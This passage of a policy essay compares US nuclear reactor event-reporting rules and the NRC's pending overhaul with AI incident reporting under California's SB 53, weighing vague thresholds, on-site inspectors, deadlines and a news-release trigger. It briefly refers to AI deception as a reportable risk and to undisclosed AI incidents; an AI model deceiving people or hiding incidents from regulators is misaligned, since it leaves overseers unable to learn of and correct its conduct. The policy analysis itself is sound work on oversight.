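The agency proposed the larger package in September, but for now operators still have to make all the calls. gHale's summary does not specify which calls the package would eliminate, so the 2024 draft remains the best guide. The comment period was to be half as long as the staff had planned in 2024. In February, the NRC expected to publish the final rule on November 23, 2026. By September, the expected date had moved to March 31, 2027, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive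 Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026).

Other parts of the overhaul could change what the reports are for. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* describes a separate 553-page proposal from July with 17 sets of changes. One would let operators use risk calculations to justify more changes to a plant without asking the NRC. If the agency approves less in advance, it will depend more on inspections and reports to learn how a plant is behaving, which is a reason to be careful about cutting advance approval and reporting at the same time.

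### Which arguments carry over to AI

The complaint about vague words applies almost unchanged to AI reporting. If reactor engineers with decades of guidance still argue over "significantly", AI developers will argue at least as much over whether deception "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". For lost emergency capability, writing more specific criteria worked and kept the duty to report in place. The dispute over safety features in 2000 also illustrates a risk in AI laws that rely on each company's own labels, because two developers could describe the same safeguard differently and only one would have to report its failure.

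NEI's argument about duplication is much weaker for AI because it depends on government inspectors who work at the plant and learn of events anyway, and AI regulators have no such inspectors. The assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI do not fill that role. The NRC's reply about voluntary practices is stronger for AI, since much of what the public knows about the incidents of 2026 came from companies that chose to disclose them.

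The argument that LERs are enough doesn't apply in California either. A reactor operator that skipped the telephone call would still have to send the NRC a detailed public account, whereas a developer in California has to file only one short report, which the public cannot read.

Whether anyone can act on the reports matters for AI as it does for nuclear power. A four-hour deadline makes sense for the NRC because officers are on duty all night and inspectors can be at the plant within a day or so. Cal OES is used to emergencies, but SB 53 gives it no inspectors to send to an AI company. Until a state agency can do something useful with a report at 3 a.m., very short deadlines make sense only for incidents where people are in immediate danger.

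The two fields differ most on the news-release trigger. NEI called reports under this trigger "courtesy calls", and the NRC's staff proposed to drop them, although the agency had earlier defended them. A nuclear regulator can perhaps do without them, since it has inspectors on site and several other triggers that would catch a serious event, but California has neither. Such a trigger would have required OpenAI to tell the state about the Hugging Face intrusion, which caused wide public concern but, according to Cal OES, did not have to be reported. Reporting it would have taken about as much effort as a phone call. The trigger would not have helped with an incident that the company kept to itself.
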